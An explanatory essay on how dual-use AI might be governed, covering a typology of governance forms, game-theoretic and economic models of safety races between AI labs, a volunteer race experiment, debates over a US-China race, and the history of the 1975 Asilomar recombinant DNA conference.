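# Forms of technology governance and their weaknesses for dual-use AI

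## What are the main ways to govern a powerful technology?

Technology governance is the rules, institutions and customs that shape how people build a technology, who gets it and how they use it. It includes laws and treaties, professional codes of conduct, and companies' promises not to sell to certain customers. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of research on the subject, includes "norms, policies, laws, processes, and institutions" in its definition. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign-policy institute, expects the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) to be just as mixed, with some bodies open only to governments and others also open to companies and civil society groups, and some commitments legally binding and others voluntary. Every form of governance has to cope with the fact that companies and countries can sometimes get ahead of their rivals by ignoring it.

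A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. Such technologies are hard to govern because a ban would sacrifice their benefits, while unrestricted access would make the harmful uses available to anyone. In 2022 a small American drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, published one of the best-known demonstrations of this problem in AI. The company uses machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, to propose potential medicines. Its program normally rewards molecules for acting on the intended target in the body and penalises them for predicted toxicity. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological security asked the company to speak about how someone could misuse such tools. For the talk, the researchers changed the program to reward toxicity instead and steered the search towards compounds like the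 nerve agent VX.

Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, reports in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that an ordinary in-house server generated 40,000 molecules above the researchers' threshold in less than six hours. They included VX and other known warfare agents, although the training data had contained no nerve agents. Many of the new molecules scored as more toxic than VX.

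Those scores are predictions, and the researchers neither made the molecules nor checked whether anyone could. Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agreed that anyone in the field could invert a toxicity model in this way, but thought it very unlikely that a real weapon would result. Manufacturing and storing a toxic substance is much harder than generating its structure on a screen, and someone planning a chemical attack already has older agents that work well enough. He is probably right about the weapon, but the test still illustrates dual use, because the helpful and harmful programs differ in little more than whether toxicity counts against a molecule or for it.

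The episode also shows how much governance happens without any law. The Swiss laboratory behind the conference reviewed the paper before the team submitted it. The team had already withheld details, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more, as Ekins recalls. The team later briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Ekins has since proposed ten safeguards. The milder ones include ethics training for computing students. Others would control access through waiting lists or by letting outsiders query a model that stays on its owner's servers. One would regulate software in industry and universities.

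### Who enforces, and when

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) classifies forms of governance by who mainly enforces them and at which stage they mainly act. The enforcers can be states, an international organisation, or non-state groups such as companies and professional bodies. The stages are development (building the technology), proliferation (its spread to more actors) and deployment (its use). For the molecule generator, a development rule might restrict who may train a model to predict toxicity. A proliferation rule would let the company keep its program but not pass it on. A deployment rule would let the program circulate but punish anyone who used it to design poisons.

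Three enforcers and three stages give nine forms.

| Stage | Enforcer | Form | How it works | A precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Non-state groups | Asilomar-style rules | Scientists agree on limits to research and shun colleagues who break them | The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA |
| Development | States | National verification | States cap a technology, check on one another and retaliate against violators | The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 |
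| Development | International body | International verification | An agency monitors development and has the authority to ensure compliance | The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 |
| Proliferation | Non-state groups | Publication norms | Researchers hold back knowledge that others could misuse | The physicist Leó Szilard's success in 1940 in stopping a paper on a plutonium bomb |
| Proliferation | States | Non-proliferation regime | States that have a technology keep it from others through rewards, penalties and export controls | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 |
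| Proliferation | International body | International monopoly | One body controls the technology and keeps others out | The Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946 for atomic energy, which failed |
| Deployment | Non-state groups | Soft law | Experts spread principles and good practice that no court enforces | Standards of professional associations |
| Deployment | States | National standards | Governments make rules on use legally binding, often in step with friendly countries | Bank capital requirements that European and American officials aligned |
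| Deployment | International body | International regulation | An international organisation sets rules on use, which countries may adopt into their own law | The World Trade Organization |

National and international verification both restrict what the parties may build and include checks on whether each party complies, so both can be called verified limits.

Forms of governance are classified by who enforces them, not by who agreed to them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 190 signatories but is still a state-enforced form, because its strength depends on what powerful states do to uphold it. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the non-state forms "subnational". They use the word for rules that companies, scientists and professional bodies enforce on one another through reputation and peer pressure, not for the laws of provinces and cities. A California law on AI therefore counts as a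 state-enforced, or national, standard, because a public authority can penalise a company that breaks it. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a comparison of AI regulation in five jurisdictions, also counts state and municipal laws as binding "hard law". The European Union's AI Act is a national standard in the same sense, although it applies across many countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat voluntary guidelines as soft law even when a government agency writes them, since only the disapproval of peers enforces them.

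By that test, some of the article's own placements look doubtful. Its figure lists the privacy principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as a precedent for national standards, but the principles bind no company until a government writes them into law. Aligned bank rules, which the article also discusses, fit better. For publication norms, the figure names a research consortium on monitoring and verification, but the Szilard story is a much clearer example. The oddest placement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which appears under national verification even though, as the article later says, the treaty has no verification system. The appendix adds to the confusion by listing "national technical means", a term for countries' own satellites and sensors, as the way states check compliance with the treaty.

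International monopoly is also a loose fit, for a different reason. Emery-Xu and colleagues class it under proliferation because it concerns how many actors hold a technology, but they note that a monopoly would also make it easier to limit development. Their definition also covers two very different situations. In one, countries deliberately hand a technology to a shared body. In the other, a company or state gets so far ahead, without needing anyone's consent, that nobody can catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues elsewhere call this outcome hegemony and treat it separately. The nine forms are best taken as pure types, and they expect any eventual arrangement for AI to combine several.

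The stage at which people want to govern a technology tends to depend on what they fear. Someone who regards AI as an imminent danger will want to act before anyone builds the dangerous version, while someone who sees mostly benefits will prefer to wait and regulate particular uses, as most AI rules did in 2024. Acting early also has a practical advantage, because if a limit on development fails, it may still be possible to stop the technology's spread or punish its use. Self-interest also affects the choice. A company or country that is unsure whether it will win a race has some reason to accept limits as insurance against losing, but one that is confident of winning will want fewer limits, or ones that keep newcomers out.

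The choice of enforcer depends on the problem. When everyone would willingly follow a common rule once they agreed on one, a professional body can publish that rule. When each party gains by breaking the rule while the others keep it, a state or an international organisation usually has to supply rewards and penalties.

### The features of AI that matter for governance

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect any sufficiently capable AI system to be dual-use because nearly all modern AI systems use the same family of machine-learning techniques. They think AI will probably change many fields deeply, unlike two earlier technologies: nuclear weapons, which transformed warfare but had little effect on most other fields, and early information technology, which reached much of the economy but changed it only mildly.

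The 2024 article opens with the toxic-molecule test and gives other examples of dual-use AI. Facial recognition has become a tool of political repression. AI could also automate the search for software flaws, which is as useful for repairing a system as for attacking it.

An AI system has three main inputs: algorithms, data and computing power, or "compute". The first two are hard to control. People can copy software and data almost for free, and determined thieves can steal them. In the United States, rules on software may also conflict with constitutional protections for speech. Skilled developers are widely scattered and sometimes publish rivals to commercial systems, as researchers did with BLOOM, an open alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3. Models like BLOOM are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The publisher cannot recall downloaded copies.

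Compute is different because it is physical and expensive. In 2024 Emery-Xu and colleagues put the computing cost of many frontier applications at around $100 million. The chips come from a narrow supply chain, and one company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Governments can restrict a step like this because few suppliers control it, which makes it a chokepoint. Using a finished model costs far less than training it. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate of a few cents per use. Far more people can therefore operate a powerful model than can create one, so regulators have fewer parties to watch if they regulate training rather than use.

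This advantage may not last. A given training run takes less compute every year as methods improve, and a country that cannot buy the best chips has a strong motive to learn to make them.

AI is also harder to govern because billions of people may use it on everyday devices, whereas specialists handle uranium. Henry Kissinger and two co-authors wrote in 2021 that no earlier technology had been at once dual-use, easily spread and potentially very destructive. Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that parts of biotechnology already fit this description, but accept that the combination is rare.

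Companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. This makes AI somewhat easier to regulate, because courts can fine companies but not great powers. Even jurisdictions without a leading AI company have imposed billion-dollar penalties on companies such as Google. But a government that sees how far companies have advanced may decide to catch up or take over, and rules that apply only to companies would then miss the most important developer. Leading companies may also be able to use their AI systems to build better ones and pull ahead of competitors, which would leave fewer but more powerful companies to regulate.

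### Accident, misuse and structural risks

The forms of governance also differ in the kinds of harm they can prevent. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is when a person uses a working system to cause harm, for instance by faking a video of a politician. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives so that even careful, well-meaning people make dangerous choices.

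Europe's railways before 1914 may have done great harm while running exactly as their builders intended. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to start and widen the First World War, though historians still argue about how much it mattered. AI could play a similar part if it let one country track another's hidden missiles and submarines. The country being tracked, afraid of losing its ability to strike back, would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

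Causes of this kind are often missed because the result looks like an ordinary accident. After a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore treats the risk categories as overlapping and warns that a separate class of structural risks would have vague boundaries.

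The toxic-molecule test is easier to classify. It was a demonstration of misuse, in which the researchers reversed the scoring on purpose. Emery-Xu and colleagues wrongly cite it as a case in which AI "accidentally recreated deadly biological agents". The agents were chemical and existed only as computer models.

These labels affect the choice of rule. Measures against misuse are meant to change one person's motives or access, and measures against accidents are meant to make an engineer more careful or competent. With a structural risk, Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue, changing any single person's behaviour may do little to reduce the danger, because the next person faces the same pressures. Everyone's incentives have to change together. Legislatures and courts can do that within a country if they have enough expertise and money, but there is no comparable authority above countries. Emery-Xu and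 colleagues add that structural risks call for action during development or proliferation, because the pressures have already had much of their effect by the time a rule on deployment applies.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Acting early has its own drawback, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young and easy to control, people do not know enough about its harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Delay makes control harder because businesses and users have by then arranged their affairs around the technology and will defend it. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that late rules for AI may come after the technology has reached people who are less willing or less able to obey them.

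The dilemma is a tendency, and regulators have often overcome it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, examines some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and describes the tension as widespread but not disabling. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, for example by emitting a known pollutant. They also succeeded with civil aviation and, more surprisingly, with nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the strongest case of his dilemma. Nuclear plants are few and are run by technically competent organisations, so engineers could build in layers of precaution before anyone fully understood how a disaster might unfold. The hard cases were harms of a previously unknown type, harms that depend heavily on how people respond to an invention, and "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities".

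AI resembles reactors in that training the largest models requires big, expensive facilities, but the capability those models provide is about as diffuse as any.

Collingridge advised keeping technology correctable, so that society could discover its mistakes and still be able to fix them. He preferred many small units to a few large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. For AI, this advice is in tension with the case for chokepoints. A handful of chip suppliers and giant data centres gives governments a point of control, but Collingridge thought this kind of commitment left a society with few ways to change course. Open-weight models avoid dependence on a few suppliers, but nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous.

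In 2024, Emery-Xu and colleagues judged that AI was still in the first half of the dilemma because too little was known to say which form of international governance would work best. Governments still have to rely mostly on arguments rather than evidence when assessing structural risks, such as an upset in the nuclear balance.

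## How does competition push safety standards down?

In a race to the bottom, each competitor gains by lowering its standards, so all of them end up with lower standards than they would have chosen together. Every AI company might prefer that all of them test their systems thoroughly, yet each might still cut its own testing short because it expects the others to release first. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that after the success of ChatGPT, Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in developing language models. Governments that compete for business can be tempted to weaken their laws for the same reason.

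Whether competition pushes safety standards down depends on what a company gains by breaking a rule while its competitors keep it. Many industries have common standards that nobody tries to escape, because a company that ignored them would only hurt itself.

### Two kinds of game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has a standard example for each case. The first is a coordination game. Suppose two AI developers each pick one of two formats for reporting safety test results. Each cell in the table lists developer A's payoff first and developer B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

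| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A uses format 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both developers do well if they use the same format and badly if they do not. Once each expects the other to use format 1, neither gains by switching, so the norm needs no outside enforcement. The only difficulty is settling on a format.

The second is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Here each developer chooses between testing its system fully and cutting corners to release it sooner.

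| | B tests fully | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cuts corners | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two competitors, A and B, each choose between testing fully and cutting corners. If B tests fully, A gets a payoff of 3 by testing fully and 5 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by testing fully and 1 by cutting corners. A does better by cutting corners either way, and so does B. They therefore end up with 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested fully. An agreement to test fully does not help by itself, because each would still gain by breaking it.

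Emery-Xu and colleagues match forms of governance to these two games. For coordination problems, they favour soft law and the norms of professional bodies, which create shared expectations. Sometimes a powerful country can solve the problem alone. The United States influences aviation safety worldwide by refusing entry to airlines that do not meet its standards, and other countries then write similar rules into their own law. Governance is still needed to prevent rival sets of standards from developing and to give small countries a say in the common one.

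In a Prisoner's Dilemma, publishing a norm doesn't change behavior unless someone changes the payoffs. If a regulator fined a developer 3 for cutting corners, the 5 in the table would become 2, the 1 would become −2, and full testing would be the developer's better choice whatever its rival did. This is why Emery-Xu and colleagues assign such problems to strong states or international bodies. They expect AI to be mostly this kind of problem, because commercial advances in AI quickly become military ones and a country whose economy grew rapidly through AI could turn that wealth into power.

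Many real disputes combine a coordination game with a prisoner's dilemma. For example, two companies may need a common test format and also have a reason to cheat on the test.

### When one defection settles the contest

Competitors often escape the Prisoner's Dilemma without a regulator because they face each other repeatedly. A developer that cuts corners today can expect its rival to do the same tomorrow. Suppose that both test fully until one of them cheats, and that both cut corners in every round after that. Let δ be the probability that there is another round. Continuing to test fully is then worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, while cheating is worth 5 now plus δ/(1 − δ) later, so cheating gains nothing if δ is at least one half. This is the logic of tit-for-tat, and a good deal of international cooperation relies on it.

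The calculation assumes that the victim of the first defection can still retaliate. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that this may not be true of advanced AI, just as it would not have been true of nuclear weapons if only one country had them. If cutting corners once lets a developer win the whole contest and collect 5 in every later round, defection is worth 5/(1 − δ). That is more than the 3/(1 − δ) from cooperating, however likely another round is, so patience and a long relationship no longer help. The remaining options are to detect a violation and stop it before it succeeds, to make winning less valuable, or to keep any single move from being decisive.

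We don't know whether AI is like this. So far, a lead of a few months in chatbots has not produced a lasting advantage. The worry is that a system could speed up its own improvement, which would make a small lead grow.

### Lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was an early attempt to calculate how much safety teams keep in a winner-takes-all contest. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

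A team's feelings about its rivals matter a great deal. The team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage Δ and its safety level s. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from overtaking is just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is attractive when

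s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore set its safety level no higher than Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, without tempting its rival to overtake, or 1 if that fraction is larger than 1. If it went higher, a rival taking even fewer precautions would win.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.2 without giving the rival a reason to overtake it, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5. The rival would then have to drop its own safety level to just under 0.3 to overtake, and it would gain nothing by doing so because conceding is also worth 0.3 to it (0.6 × 0.5). If enmity falls to 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution. How careful the leader can be therefore depends on how much the rival would hate to lose, which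 the leader does not control.

The formula also helps explain why crowded races are dangerous, since the gap between the best team and the second best tends to shrink as more teams compete. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more teams and more enmity between them can both raise the risk, especially where taking risks matters more than skill.

The most surprising result in *Racing to the precipice* is that the danger can grow when teams know more about one another. In the two-team case, a leader that knows it is 0.6 ahead can take substantial safety precautions without losing its lead, even against a bitter enemy, but one that knows it is only 0.02 ahead can take almost none. Openness about capabilities would therefore be a poor remedy for a close race, at least without some limit on the risks that the teams may take.

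*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models how uncertainty and information give competing states reasons to deploy risky technology or spend too little on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues later used that work to warn that export controls that slow a rival down without stopping it could make the rival's AI more dangerous. A state with less computing power that faces a serious security threat may be more willing to take risks and less willing to accept the "safety tax", the performance or time lost to precautions.

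These conclusions rest on the 2013 model, which is very simple. In the model, safety makes a disaster less likely but never helps a team win, whereas a real company may lose customers to a rival if its product is unsafe. The teams also move only once, with no regulator and no chance to bargain.

### Three labs and the price of a month

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the same kind of contest in more detail in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Three labs compete during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among serving customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. In the main scenario, the racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and finish the period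 in 18 months. Under a common rule that sets the same share for all three, they would take 69 months.

In the model, slowing down helps because safety knowledge builds up over time, so a lab knows more about how to control each dangerous level of capability when it reaches it. But slowing down also leaves the lab exposed for longer to the systems it already has. Gan measures the total danger as a cumulative hazard H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant. The central quantity is how much H must fall before a lab will accept one more month of delay.

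For a racing lab that threshold is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future income, κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves a lab's chance of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.0025, κ at about 0.075 and π at 0.5. A racing lab then demands a reduction of about 0.083 for each month it gives up. Under a common rule the labs would accept the month for 0.0025, a thirty-third as much.

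Two forces make up the difference. The first, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a catastrophe at any lab would destroy the business of all three, but a lab deciding whether to speed up counts only the threat to its own. The second is the contest for commercial leadership. With the chosen values, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together. For the labs as a group, this contest is pure waste, because one of them wins the prize however fast they all go.

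The contest is by far the larger term in the formula, contributing 0.075 of the 0.083. Its share of the extra risk, however, depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, but if he removes the externality first, the contest accounts for only 39%. No single percentage can separate the two forces because they multiply each other: a lab that ignores most of the danger will also chase the prize harder.

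One lab acting alone achieves little. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound all three. A voluntary promise by all three to slow down would not last either, because each would gain by speeding up again.

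Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, and concludes that it will not slow the race. The accord leaves labs free to choose their speed, so the reward for arriving early stays the same. Better safety work may even encourage them to go faster. When Gan raises every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, the labs also raise capability research to 75%, leaving no compute for customers. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75% to about 54%. That would be a large gain, so the result supports keeping the audits and adding a speed limit. Gan does not model how well the accord's audits would work.

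The paper's other remedy is for every lab to publish its capability findings at once, so that all would share one frontier. No lab could get ahead, which would end the contest. Each lab's research would also bring the danger and the benefits forward for everyone in equal proportion, which would remove the externality. With both gone, the labs would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. Gan presents this as an ideal case. In practice, releases come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so the model excludes the harm that malicious people could do with the published findings. The remedy is also different from releasing a finished open-weight model while keeping the next one secret.

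### What the numbers depend on

The catastrophe probabilities are assumptions in a scenario or follow from those assumptions. Gan takes the 75% figure for full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating it from evidence. The 18 months come from the same example. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend exactly half their compute on research. The model therefore cannot confirm that competition produces this speed. It shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to go this fast, and how they would behave under other rules.

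If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, and the contest explains 44% of the gap, down from 65%, when Gan averages the two orders of removal. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest produces the assumed research share, because the labs' impatience and the externality already push them past it. Gan acknowledges that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, but those are not estimates for a takeoff at full speed.

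The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is then packed into fewer months, so hurrying through it reduces exposure by more. But if Gan keeps the strength of the contest fixed, labs facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff still race as fast as the model allows. A more basic assumption is that people learn something about safety by waiting. If they don't, delay only prolongs the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

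The common rule would leave only 0.06% of compute for capability research, which is close to a halt. One reason may be that Gan leaves out the labs' customer revenue and the benefits the public would lose by waiting. If the rule could delay completion by no more than a year, the best research share would be 7.7% and the probability of catastrophe would be 47%. This result is probably more useful for actual policy than the 69-month one.

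Gan's labs also pick one research share and stick to it. Real competitors watch each other and respond.

### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond. They recruited volunteers online, matched them in pairs and asked each to play a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 people. In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an Unsafe one by 1.5 steps. The players also earned points in each round:

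| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth onwards it had a 20% chance of ending. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. This risk rose with how often the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

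The risk of a setback turns this game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. A single round isn't one, since two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones. Over an average game, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 68 each before accounting for the risk of a setback. That falls to about 61 if the maximum risk is 10% and 27 if it is 60%.

The results did not support either of the researchers' main preregistered hypotheses. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90% (a negligible standardised effect of −0.03). A separate test of people's appetite for risk did not predict how they played. The group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference of about 0.3 standard deviations from each of the other groups.

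The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis and is fragile. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step a player was behind was associated with roughly 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis omits the player's first-round choice. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated association is reversed.

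The opponent's last move is a better predictor of whether a player chooses Unsafe. In the simpler analyses, players had more than twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Even this link weakens in the analysis the researchers planned beforehand, which allows for some pairs being generally more inclined to take risks than others. In that analysis, the odds rise by about a third, and the increase narrowly misses statistical significance.

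A game like this can show that people with no grudge against each other and little money at stake may still copy a rival's risky move. That makes the mechanism psychologically plausible, but it doesn't show how strongly companies or states respond to the same pressure. An AI company decides through boards, engineers and lawyers, and it has a reputation to protect. A state may believe that its survival is at stake. In the experiment, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while the most serious AI accidents would mainly hurt other people. Fernández Domingos and Han also kept the competition the same in every group, so they could not compare their players with people who developed the technology without a rival.

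### Is there really a race?

Some scholars think that talk of a race does more harm than the race itself. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes a version of this argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He documents how companies and politicians use the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win, which he calls "Regulation Sacrifice." Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not burden developers with European-style rules. In 2025 OpenAI told the US government that state AI laws could weaken national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. In China, where officials use similar language, the government dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI but kept strict controls on content.

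Abiri argues that deregulation would give a country what its supporters promise only if a temporary lead lasted, safety rules caused serious delay, and arriving first brought more security than the hurried deployment destroyed. On the first condition, he cites a user ranking of chatbots in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure at the time. In late 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models were still only months behind the leading American systems.

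If Abiri is right about all three, a country would do better to keep its safety rules whatever its rival did, so the situation is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Better information would be enough to stop deregulation, without a treaty. If he is wrong about even part of this, countries would still have some incentive to weaken their rules.

Defenders of speed reply that even a short lead can be worth having. Janet Egan, Paul Scharre and Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, whom Abiri cites for the opposing view, consider it critical that breakthroughs happen in the United States. Scharre had earlier written an article debunking the idea of an AI arms race, so a person can reject that label and still want to be ahead. User ratings of chatbots are also weak evidence about military usefulness. And if AI begins to speed up AI research, rivals may not catch up as they have in the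 past. Abiri concedes that giving up regulation might be rational if a year's superiority brought decisive strategic benefits, but he denies that it would.

Whether or not the United States and China are really in a race, a company that wrongly expects its rival to release an untested system next month has the same reason to hurry as one that expects it correctly. Lobbyists who exaggerate a race can therefore help to start one. Companies also clearly compete for customers and investment, and evidence against a race between Washington and Beijing is not evidence against that commercial competition.

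### When the pressure is strong or weak

The size of the reward for being first probably matters most. In Gan's main scenario, halving the advantage of arriving early reduces racing labs' research share from 50% to 8% and extends the takeoff period from 18 months to about 29. Doubling the advantage raises their research share to the maximum. Markets where customers can easily switch to a later, better product are therefore safer than markets that lock them in. Sharing the benefits with the losers also makes the race safer, since it lowers what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

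Fewer competitors usually means less pressure. In Gan's scenario, two labs would spend 11% of their compute on research, while four would spend as much as they could. The distance between competitors also matters. A developer with a secure lead can be more careful, so a policy that closes the gap without limiting the risks developers take may make everyone less safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues raise this worry about caps on AI development, which could keep many developers close together just short of a major advance.

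Competitors also have less reason to take a risk if they will suffer for it themselves. If two players in the volunteers' game must each choose always Safe or always Unsafe, then neither gains by leaving mutual safety once the maximum risk exceeds about 52%. However, both playing Unsafe also remains stable until the risk reaches about 92%. A large enough private loss thus turns the problem into something like a coordination game, in which trust and clear expectations can do much to get both players to choose Safe. Liability laws could have a similar effect on companies, at least for accidents small enough that someone is still able to pay damages.

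Fernández Domingos and Han point out that safe play is still vulnerable to a player who chooses Unsafe once, gains half a step and plays Safe for the rest of the game. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, this strategy wins the race at almost no risk. An opponent who notices and responds in the next round can draw level again if the game is still going.

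## Can scientists and companies govern themselves?

The people who build AI have written many of the rules for it so far. Researchers decide which results to publish, companies set their own safety policies, and professional bodies issue standards. Emery-Xu and colleagues see two good reasons to leave part of this work to these groups: they often understand the risks of a new technology best, and they can revise a rule much faster than a legislature can. Supporters of self-governance often cite a 1975 conference where biologists agreed on limits for genetic engineering.

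### The pause before Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to splice genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A later step would have put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and then postponed that step.

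*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the worry spread as the technique became easier. In 1972 a doctoral student in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to other DNA cut the same way. By June 1973 researchers had used it to combine DNA that made bacteria resistant to two different antibiotics. Scientists who heard about this at a conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead the work.

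In July 1974 Berg's committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would have given bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to the DNA of other viruses or to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another.

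Many scientists protested the moratorium, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. This was an achievement in a competitive field, although scientists gave up fairly little by complying, because the letter covered a narrow set of experiments and called for a conference early the next year to decide what to do next.

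A less famous rule from the same period worked less well. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), was reluctant to share his hybrid viruses with other laboratories unless they acknowledged the hazards and took precautions. At a meeting in 1971, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, told him how he could be forced to hand them over. The NIH later made recipients sign an agreement like the one Lewis wanted, but Fredrickson notes that a number of researchers did not keep it. Some scientists also resented precautions that would slow their work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a 1973 meeting at which Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer, and argued for accepting some risk.

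### Four levels of containment

The main conference took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the final list of about 150 scientists, about 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries. They were leading molecular biologists, and none officially represented an organisation. A few lawyers spoke, and 16 journalists could attend if they published nothing until the conference ended.

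The scientists had to decide how to restart research whose dangers nobody could measure without doing some of it. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, explains that microbes can escape from a laboratory by accident and then multiply. The research itself could therefore put the public at risk, so restricting only its later uses would not have been enough.

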